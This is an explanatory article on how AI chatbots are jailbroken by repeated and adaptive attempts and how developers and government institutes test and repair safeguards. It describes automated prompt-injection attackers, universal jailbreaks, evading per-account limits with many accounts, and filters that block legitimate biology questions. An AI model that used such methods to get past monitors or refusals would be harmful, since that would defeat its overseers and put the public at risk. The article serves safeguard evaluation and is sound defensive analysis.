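Better training helps a lot against 3,000 attempts, but the customer can get back to a 78% chance of success by making 30,000. The shop could instead leave the chatbot as it is and suspend any account after 100 attempts, which limits the chance of success to about 5%. This only works if the customer can't easily open more accounts, since thirty accounts with 100 attempts each would allow 3,000 attempts again.

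The formula gives the chance of at least one success, but a long project needs many. If the customer wants ten different endings and makes 3,000 attempts at each, the chance of getting all ten is only about 8%. With a universal jailbreak, the search has to succeed only once.

### What happens when researchers ask 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested the effect of repeated attempts on five small open-weight models. They used 313 harmful requests from a standard test set, with no jailbreak added. They first collected one answer to each request with randomness turned off, and four of the five models gave harmful answers to fewer than 2% of the requests. They then turned randomness on and collected 10,000 answers to each request. The share of requests that got at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to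 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model.

An AI judge graded those answers, and with more than 15 million of them, even a very good judge makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, then by the formula 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer when none had. If the judge's errors were spread evenly, its actual error rate can't have been higher than about one in 50,000, because more of Olmo's requests would then have been flagged. So error could account for much of Olmo's increase but not for most of Llama's.

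The five models are also far weaker than the leading chatbots, and the researchers tested them without classifiers or account monitoring. The experiment is good evidence that a refusal can be a matter of probability, but it can't be used to estimate *p* for a commercial chatbot asked about anthrax.

### Where the formula misleads

Real automated attempts are not independent, because a program can learn from its failures. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that sends a prompt, observes the response and then sends a better prompt, so *p* rises over time. If the chance in the bookshop example doubled after every 500 attempts, the customer would have an 83% chance of success within 1,500 attempts, compared with 78% within 3,000 when the chance stayed the same. The chance of success within the first 100 attempts would still be about 5%, so suspending accounts early is even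 more valuable against a program that learns.

The formula can also err in the other direction, since *p* may be zero for some requests, which would then never succeed however often they were repeated. Olmo gave no harmful answer to about 82% of the requests in 10,000 tries each, but that doesn't prove that it never would. If 10,000 independent attempts all fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that *p* is below about 3 in 10,000.

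The chance of success then depends on whether the attacker repeats one request or varies it. If there are 2,000 ways of asking for the murderer's name, of which 1,999 never work and one always does, the average success rate is again 1/2,000. A customer who picks one wording and repeats it 3,000 times will almost certainly fail, but a customer who tries each wording once is certain to succeed.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a version of the formula that gives each request *i* its own probability *pᵢ*. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*). They found that much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword their requests, with no attempt at trickery, the chance of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders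 of magnitude.

This concentration makes forecasting possible. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured the highest probabilities in a small sample of requests about dangerous substances and extrapolated to a much larger number. From 900 requests they predicted the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts can help a developer decide whether a model is ready for release. However, the method assumes that later requests resemble the earlier ones, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

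### Counting attempts

A refusal rate measured on single requests is a poor guide to how a model will hold up against a persistent attacker. If *p* were 1/2,000 for each of the 313 requests in the experiment, a test that asked each one once would find no failures about 86% of the time. The developer could truthfully report a perfect score for a model that 3,000 attempts would probably break. Testing with single answers can also rank models incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but after 10,000 tries the figure was 74% for Llama and 64% for Qwen.

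One remedy is to report results by the number of attempts. OpenAI does this in one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, where attackers adapt to the model's answers during a conversation. The model passes at *n* attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*. Readers can then look up the result for a casual user who tries a few times or a determined one who tries many, which they can't do with a single refusal rate. Astra did better on this test than its predecessors.

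The other remedy is to limit *n* itself, which requires monitoring accounts. A classifier that reads one message at a time can't do this, because the 3,000th attempt may look no worse than the first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that "would not be clear from any single moment". An account that passes a set threshold may go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. Repeated attempts to get usable help with biological or chemical weapons can count against the account. OpenAI may then monitor it more closely, restrict what it can ask about, or ban it.

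Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' apps, where thousands of users may share one account. Those companies can attach an identifier to each user's requests so that OpenAI can act against the person making the attempts without cutting off everyone else. The identifier is optional, so this protection depends partly on the app's maker.

A flagged account can also face a stricter model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which deals with hacking, explains that Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. In the formula, *p* falls as the suspicious attempts add up, which works against any increase in *p* from the program's learning.

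These measures also hinder legitimate users. A vaccine laboratory may send hundreds of similar questions about a dangerous bacterium in a week, and a limit of 100 would stop its work. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool". The system card does not give the threshold that triggers a review, so outsiders can't work out how many attempts an attacker would get.

### Was such detection active in London?

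The New York Times does not say whether the company limited the number of prompts or had any system watching for them.

There are innocent reasons why nothing might have stopped the testers. If they were running an open-weight model on their own computers, no company was counting their attempts. If they were working with the developer, it may have exempted them from its limits, since a company that bans its own testers after 100 attempts learns little about the rest of its safeguards. OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5.6 a special connection that mirrored the public product and showed them how its classifiers had labelled each message. If the London testers had a similar arrangement, their result would be like the 78% in the bookshop example, and a member of the public's result might be closer to the 5%.

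If the testers had an ordinary account and the usual detection was running, the company has little excuse for missing the attempts. Thousands of prompts from one source, all aimed at getting the same forbidden answer, should be among the easier kinds of misuse to detect.

It would also help to know whether the program learned from its earlier attempts. Under the formula, a few attempts by hand will probably fail, as the experts' did, so repetition alone could explain the program's success. If so, a limit on attempts would have been an effective defence. But the newspaper calls the program a "custom algorithm", which suggests that it did more than repeat attempts. A program that learns quickly might succeed before it reaches any limit that ordinary users could tolerate.

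### Developers run the same search

Developers also automate the search, to find weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI argues that human red-teaming, though still necessary, is too slow to keep pace with new models and can't produce enough examples of successful attacks to train on. It therefore built GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and trained it against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

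GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which means planting instructions that divert an AI system from what it is supposed to do. This differs from persuading a chatbot to discuss anthrax, but the search for a successful attack is similar. In one set of scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family, now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

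That is one in 2,000, which happens to match the invented figure for the bookshop. But 0.05% is an average over many different situations, and the attempts come from a program that adapts, so it would be wrong to put it into the formula and conclude that 3,000 attempts have a 78% chance of success. Still, a failure rate that looks negligible on a chart can matter when someone can run an automated program for an afternoon.

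OpenAI reports using over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6. A GPU is a chip suited to running AI models, and the figure is in hours of one standard type, the A100. A single A100 would need about 80 years to do that much work. The company planned to continue the search after release.

OpenAI tried the best jailbreak from this search on a set of hacking tasks. With the safeguards watching but not blocking, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack had hardly reduced its abilities. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports new rounds with stronger attacking programs and retests against earlier jailbreaks.

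Unlike an attacker, a developer can make as many attempts as it can pay for without risking a suspended account, and each repair protects every user at once. But an attacker needs only one weakness that the developer's programs have missed, and those programs did not find every weakness in 700,000 hours. In every round of testing on GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute's experts still found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours, though they had a better view of the safeguards than a real attacker would. The institute also automates some of this work and published research on automated attacks in February 2026.

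## How findings are reported to companies and repaired

When the institute's testers find a jailbreak, they report it privately to the developer. The developer's engineers reproduce it, change the safeguards and let the testers try again. The most detailed public account of this cycle is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It covers the biology safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer.

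The work began in May 2025 and continued through the release of both products that summer, with the two teams meeting about once a week. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its rules or to train its classifiers further. Several of the problems were gaps in the product's setup that let harmful material in or out without triggering the moderation system. The bookshop would have such a gap if its classifier read replies shown on screen but not those sent by email.

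According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards were much stronger by the end. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished developing the attack.

### What the testers could see

An ordinary attacker sees only an answer or a refusal. OpenAI gave the institute five further kinds of access.

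Testers could use unreleased prototypes of the safeguards to find weaknesses before any customer could exploit them, while the design was still easy to change. However, a result on a prototype may not hold for the released version.

OpenAI also supplied "helpful-only" models, from which it had removed certain guardrails. Testers can compare a jailbroken model's answers with those of a model that doesn't refuse, to see whether the jailbreak has made them worse. Helpful-only models also help testers study the filters around the model. If the bookshop's chatbot always names the murderer when asked, but the customer doesn't see the name, the classifier must have blocked it.

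Testers could see from OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse which answers the company considered harmful. Without it, they might have spent a day extracting an answer that OpenAI considered harmless. They could also check whether the safeguards enforced the policy as written.

The monitor that decides whether to block an answer is an AI model that writes out its reasoning first. A tester who can read this reasoning may learn why an attempt failed, while a blocked attacker learns only that it did. The tester may also notice a mistake in the reasoning even when the monitor reached the right decision.

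Finally, OpenAI switched off some protections during testing, including account bans, so that a strong safeguard could not hide a weak one behind it.

Safeguards also need to be tested together, because separate tests don't show whether the same attacks defeat all of them. Suppose the bookshop chatbot's refusals stop nine in ten attacks, and its classifier also stops nine in ten. If the two fail independently, one attack in 100 gets through. If the same attacks defeat both, one in ten does. OpenAI found end-to-end testing of the whole system especially useful because it exposed gaps in the product's setup. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, to make the two less likely to fail together.

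### Anthropic's classifiers

On the same day as OpenAI, Anthropic published an account of its work with the British and American institutes, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government testers had attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard Claude against jailbreaks, before and after release.

Anthropic supplied models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy target and adapt it to harder ones. It also showed them the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could see whether an attempt was nearly successful or hopeless. An ordinary user sees the same blocked reply in both cases. Anthropic also shared its list of known weaknesses so that the testers didn't have to rediscover them.

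Several findings led to targeted repairs. In one case, Anthropic restructured its safeguards after a universal jailbreak, because blocking that one attack would have left the underlying weakness in place. A redesign can stop a whole class of attacks, but it takes more work than a patch and may introduce new weaknesses, so the testers have to start again.

### GPT-5.5, where nobody checked the repair

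In April 2026 the last step of this cycle failed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the institute tested the model's safeguards against hacking requests. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had provided, including in multi-step tasks. (This is presumably the six-hour test that The New York Times mentioned.) OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model without the institute having been able to verify that the final safeguards worked.

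GPT-5.5 was good enough at hacking for this to matter. *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*, AISI's post on the model, describes it as the second to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulated attacks. It succeeded in one of ten attempts at an attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The attack would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

Other red teams also attacked GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak it had verified from their work. OpenAI makes no such statement about the institute's jailbreak, so the public can't tell whether that one still worked on launch day. The institute's blog lists no later test of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

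The configuration mistake was an ordinary accident, and OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing it. But if the original attack took six hours, the institute could probably have checked the repair quickly once it had a working version. OpenAI did not wait for that check, and the institute has no legal power to make a company wait. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group had judged the safeguards sufficient.

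The testing of GPT-5.6 in July went through several rounds. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. OpenAI had also tightened the strongest model's safeguards against hacking, so that they blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before. It acknowledged that this would hinder some legitimate users, and let them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

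GPT-6 Astra's safeguards later improved on hacking as well as biology. The model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The institute's guidance to developers

The institute had already published advice on how to judge safeguards. In February 2025, AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommended five steps to developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
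2. List the safeguards planned for the released system.
3. Collect evidence that they work, using third parties to gather or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

The institute also sees value in showing the final reasoning to outsiders and publishing a version with the sensitive parts removed. In the GPT-5.5 case, OpenAI used third parties, but the institute's evidence was about safeguards that OpenAI had since changed, so a developer following the five steps would still need evidence about the new safeguards.

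The advice doesn't specify how strong safeguards need to be. In May 2025, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presented one possible way to decide, developed with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. It uses a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer has red teams attack its safeguards, estimates how much effort an attacker would need, and uses a mathematical model to estimate how much misuse this obstacle would prevent. After release, the developer keeps updating the estimate, for example with reports from a bounty programme that pays people for jailbreaks. If the risk rises above a limit set in advance, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or change how it offers the model.

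Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people a year would try to misuse a model. If a jailbreak took ten hours to find, 95 of them would give up, leaving five. If someone then found a method that took one hour, perhaps only 60 would give up, leaving 40. A developer that had set its limit at ten people a year would have to act.

Nobody knows how many people would try, or how soon they would give up, so a developer that wants to release a model can choose optimistic figures. Still, outsiders can dispute a published figure more easily than an unexplained judgement that the safeguards are sufficient, and a limit set in advance is harder to ignore.

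### The comparison with software flaws

Software companies have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately and allows a few months for a fix before publishing. Since 1988 the American organization CERT/CC has received such reports and coordinated repairs when a flaw affects several companies (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*).

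In September 2025 the institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considered how much of this practice would work for AI safeguards. They broadly welcomed programmes that invite the public to report jailbreaks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advised developers to define what counts as a success, address known weaknesses before opening a programme, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme does not by itself make a model safer. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* highlighted their warning that a company without mature security processes might mishandle reports.

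*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Even when a company can be contacted, a report may not get a personal reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the maker of Grok, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

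The comparison works well for the ordinary software around a model. In July 2025, American testers at CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. By combining these flaws with an attack on the AI itself, they could take control of the computer systems the agent was using. The combined attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The gaps the British institute found in the chatbot's setup were probably of this kind too, since a company can close a route around its moderation system once it knows the route exists.

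It works less well for the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explains why by comparing prompt injection with a well-known software flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a website box meant for ordinary information, such as a name, and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and information separate, so that the database never treats a name as a command. The flaw was once common and is now rare. A language model has no such separation, because it processes everything as text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

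Jailbreaks are hard to fix because a chatbot's refusal is only a likely response, and there is no faulty line of code for an engineer to correct. More training can make one attack fail while a variation on it still works.

This makes repairs harder to check. If an old jailbreak fails 100 times in a row after a repair, its success rate could still be as high as 3%. The test also covers only that jailbreak, so a retest has to include a search for new attacks, as the institute's later rounds on GPT-5.6 did.

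It also makes publication riskier. Publishing a software flaw does little harm once most users have installed the fix, but a published jailbreak might help someone find a variation that still works, or might work unchanged on another company's model. That is a good reason to keep a jailbreak secret for longer than a software flaw.

### Who decides what the public learns

The institute's safeguard testing is voluntary and largely confidential, so companies have a good deal of control over it. In the biology work, OpenAI's policies defined what counted as misuse, and in the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests. In both cases the public learned the details from OpenAI's own publications. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts in September 2025, AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* was a short statement referring readers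 to them. A company could also decline a test it expected to fail, and the public might never find out.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe similar problems for researchers outside government. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. In his experience, companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee to act. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving biological and other weapons, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that participants must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss even repaired weaknesses without the company's consent. The institute's own agreements with companies may be better.

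The main argument for cooperating with companies is that it gives the institute access it could not get otherwise. A company might withdraw that access if the institute published every failure as soon as it found one. The access also allows the institute to inform the government about the risks, even if the public never hears of a test.

The companies have also published unflattering results. OpenAI disclosed the six-hour jailbreak, the failed check on GPT-5.5 and the institute's success in every round against GPT-5.6. These disclosures are decent evidence that companies don't hide all bad news, though outsiders can't know what they have left out.

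The access justifies keeping methods confidential, and perhaps delaying publication until a repair is ready, but not leaving the company to announce the outcome. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports, grade them by a common standard, tell every affected company and publish how long each took to make repairs. The institute could similarly publish the date it reported a weakness, the date the company repaired it, and whether the repair passed a retest. It could do so for the anthrax test without naming the chatbot.

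## Biology safeguards in Claude

Anthropic tells its customers in some detail how its filters handle biology questions, so outsiders can follow the process without the special access the institute gets. Anthropic's most capable models come in two forms. Claude Fable is for general use, while Claude Mythos is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted and is available only to people and organisations Anthropic has vetted. Version 5 of both came out on 9 June 2026, followed by 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November.

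### What happens to a biology question

A classifier checks users' requests to Fable. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, it also checks everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and anything stored in the chatbot's memory. If a student uploads her lecture notes on viruses and asks Fable to explain a page, the notes could therefore trigger the classifier even if her question is harmless.

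If the classifier doesn't flag the request, Fable answers, though a check can still stop the answer partway. If the classifier flags the request, the system sends it to a less capable Claude model, which answers in the same conversation. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The fallback model was Opus 4.8 in June and, for biology, Opus 5 by August. The student sees a notice about the switch and a label showing which model wrote the answer.

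The conversation then stays with Opus until she switches back. If she switches back while her original question is still in the conversation, the classifier may flag it again. She can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. When companies build their own products on Fable, flagged requests are blocked by default, and the companies have to set up the fallback themselves. Opus has its own safeguards and may block the request too.

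Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before any answer appears, in order "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". At Fable 5's launch price, a prompt of a few hundred words costs about half a cent, so 3,000 attempts by a program like the London team's would cost only around $15. The charge matters more for very long prompts or much larger searches.

Keeping records of traffic is more useful against repeated attempts. Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, including that of business customers, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

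### Why Anthropic reroutes instead of refusing

Anthropic had long used classifiers to block a narrow range of requests about biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough. It worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test from gene therapy, they made better predictions about a virus's outer shell than specialised protein software did.

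A lot of harmless biology looks like the dangerous kind, so blocking more requests would also block legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with such work could come from a drug company or from a poisoner claiming to work for one.

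Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions going to Opus. It said the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it improved the filter. Such a broad filter would have been hard to defend if it had simply refused questions, because a student asking an ordinary question about cells would have got no answer. With rerouting, the student gets an answer from Opus, which was also among the company's best models. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

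Rerouting works best where the two models differ most. A team of experts working on a new weapon would lose the extra ability that made Fable worrying. A student with an ordinary question about cells loses little, because Opus 5 is probably about as good as Fable at answering it. Rerouting does much less to stop a beginner who wants help with a known weapon, because Anthropic treats Opus 5 as capable of giving that help too. In that case, safety depends on Opus's own refusals and classifiers.

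The notice also shows an attacker that the classifier caught the attempt. A silent switch would avoid this, but honest customers would then wrongly think they were reading Fable's answer.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic sorts the danger into two thresholds, which it sets in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for catastrophic risks. "CB" stands for chemical and biological. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) defines them roughly as follows:

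- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2** concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can stand in for the rare human experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. With the model, a well-funded team could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

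Anthrax is a known agent, so the request in the London test belongs with CB-1.

| Models | Date | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached, but near the border |
| Opus 5 | By August 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached, with some uncertainty |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Presumably the same | Not reached |

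The CB-1 entries are worded "treated as" because Anthropic finds it hard to tell whether a model has passed the threshold and applies the protections anyway. The entry for 5.2 is inferred from the earlier, less capable models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable still has strong biology safeguards and biomedical researchers can apply to use Mythos.

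The CB-2 decision was harder. Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The strongest evidence that the model had reached the threshold came from an exercise in defending crops. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams, which suggested that the model had made up for their lack of specialist knowledge. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

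But with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five even if specialist knowledge made no difference, so the result fits Anthropic's reading but doesn't prove it. The 40 to 95 days were also the graders' estimate, not a measured time for a team working without the model.

The strongest evidence against CB-2 was that the model rarely produced new ideas and had poor judgement. It sometimes carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. Anthropic couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

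In September Anthropic repeated the rice exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Biologists who had tested both models for weapons-related help rated Mythos 5.1 as no better than Mythos 5, and sometimes worse.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Mythos 5.2's results from an exercise involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders thought the submissions would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. No submission so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but he wants to know what score would have crossed the line, and he isn't convinced that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump in advance. An outside review by MCNAIR of the 5.1 decision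 also points out how much depends on tests that need many human experts. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May.

Anthropic also changed the definition of CB-2 in 2026, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A model might, for example, make a mediocre team much faster without replacing any particular expert. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could probably already speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and improve their chances of success, which is alarming for a model below the threshold.

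The label has mattered less than one might expect, because Anthropic put the broad filters on Fable 5 even though it judged the model to be below CB-2. A bigger problem is that CB-2 concerns well-funded teams, which are also the most able to avoid the filters altogether. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined effort could have a significant chance of using Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the model. It did not believe such states were making this a priority.

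### A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

Before the June launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which it reported as a test of Fable 5's hacking safeguards. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic gave no such figure for biology. The system card lists a bug bounty among the protections for CB-1 but doesn't give the number of hours or the results.

The hacking result may not apply to biology, because the institute's timed tests showed that one model's safeguards can differ widely between subjects. Fable's biology filter might be stronger or weaker than its hacking filter.

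Even for hacking, a search that found nothing needs careful interpretation. If the testers had the same small chance of success in every hour and needed 100 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours would be about 1 in 22,000. If they needed 1,000 hours on average, that chance would be 37%. So the result is good evidence against a jailbreak that such testers could find in 100 hours, but it is compatible with one that takes them 1,000. With 95% confidence, it rules out averages below about 330 hours.

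The bounty's 1,000 hours would far exceed the seven hours in the institute's best-known test if all testers were equally skilled. But a hundred people trying for ten hours each also add up to 1,000 hours, and none of them may get as far as one expert who works on the problem for six months. Anthropic does not give the number of testers or their experience in its announcement. It does mention that the UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief first period of testing, so a few hours of the right people's time may be more useful than hundreds of hours of a bounty.

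A bounty program also reveals only the jailbreaks that people report. Someone who finds a good one may not report it, particularly if a criminal would pay more for it than Anthropic would. The result applies only to the safeguards in place at the time.

Still, a bounty is a good way to find easy attacks, because many people try many different things. Finding none suggests that a casual attacker would probably fail too. This is close to Anthropic's goal. It thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and wants the remaining ones to take enough time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

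The later evidence is also mostly about hacking. Anthropic disputed one hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch. In the September system card, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is a weaker statement than finding no universal jailbreak. "Critical" is the highest of five levels on the draft scale that Anthropic published when Fable 5 returned after its withdrawal in June, and a jailbreak one level below could still be serious.

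The most useful public result on biology is FAR.AI's July search, which found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August to let more questions through, so the July result is weaker evidence about the filter used since then. Attackers facing the June filter had to hide that a request was about biology at all, but now they may only need to make a dangerous request look innocent, which Anthropic believes sophisticated attackers know how to do.

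### What the filters cost ordinary users

At launch, Anthropic estimated that its new safeguards would affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The estimate covered biology, chemistry, hacking and attempts to copy the model, so biology's share must have been smaller.

An average like this doesn't show which users are affected. Suppose 3% of sessions involve biology and nearly all of them fall back to Opus, while no others do. The average would be about 3%, which sounds minor, but a biology teacher would run into the filter in almost every session, while most programmers would never notice it.

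Complaints came quickly. The day after the launch, The News International published *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). The headline was slightly unfair, since app users would normally get an answer from Opus, but people who had paid for Fable were getting a different model. Anthropic later admitted it had known the filter would frustrate legitimate users.

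On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower filter, which had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should flag, describing harmless uses in more detail, and had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then created new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier on them.

Claude Fable 5's looser biology safeguards mainly benefit people who want help with lab results, symptoms or schoolwork, and health workers with clinical questions. Researchers gained much less. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the filter still covers dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic itself did not yet consider Fable usable for professional biology research or drug development. For professionals, it offers the Life Sciences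 Verification Program, which gives approved users models with looser biology safeguards, including Mythos. That may suit a large drug company better than a doctoral student with a single question.

There is no documented link between these changes and the anthrax test in May. Anthropic said it used the broad filter because of the new model's abilities and the narrower one because of the number of false alarms, and neither announcement mentioned the test. No one has said publicly whether the chatbot in the test was Claude.

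### False alarms and misses

A classifier can mistakenly flag a harmless question (a false alarm) or let a dangerous one through (a miss). Anthropic deliberately accepts some false alarms by having its classifier block a band of questions that are very probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. It calls this band a safety margin.

Dangerous requests are presumably very rare, and this has a surprisingly large effect. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million biology questions, of which 100 come from someone planning harm. A broad filter flags 99% of the dangerous questions and 20% of the innocent ones. A narrower filter flags 95% of the dangerous questions and 3% of the innocent ones. (All of these figures are invented, except that the drop from 20% to 3% matches Anthropic's 85%.)

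| | Broad filter | Narrower filter |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | about 200,000 | about 30,000 |
| Dangerous questions caught | 99 | 95 |
| Dangerous questions missed | 1 | 5 |

The broad filter catches almost every dangerous question, but only about one in 2,000 of the questions it flags is dangerous, compared with about one in 300 for the narrower filter. A single flag is therefore very poor evidence that someone means harm, and a company that closed an account after every flag would mostly punish students and doctors. This is another argument for rerouting, which does little harm to wrongly flagged users.

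Switching to the narrower filter spares about 170,000 innocent questions and lets through four more dangerous ones. The switch is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 42,500 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss could be worse than that, because it might, at the very worst, contribute to thousands of deaths, while a false alarm might mean a slightly worse explanation of a blood test. But most misses would come to nothing, because an attacker needs many good answers and then has to do the laboratory work. Nobody knows the true ratio. Rerouting makes each false alarm less harmful than flat refusal would, so it justifies a broader filter.

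A company can also improve the classifier so that false alarms fall without a rise in misses. Anthropic describes the August update partly as this kind of improvement, saying the classifier became better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. It checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. But it published no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether misses rose when false alarms fell by about 85%.

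Anthropic can't simply count misses in its records, because the filter didn't flag them, and in the example only five are among nearly a million unflagged questions. It would have to run both versions of the classifier on the same set of dangerous test questions, including disguised ones. It could publish the percentage each version missed without publishing the questions.

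## Biology safeguards in ChatGPT, Gemini and open-weight models

OpenAI protects ChatGPT in much the same way as Anthropic protects Claude, but OpenAI's system blocks the answer to a dangerous biology question, while Anthropic's hands the question to a less capable model. OpenAI rates each ChatGPT model before release, and the rating determines which protections the model needs.

### What a "High" rating means

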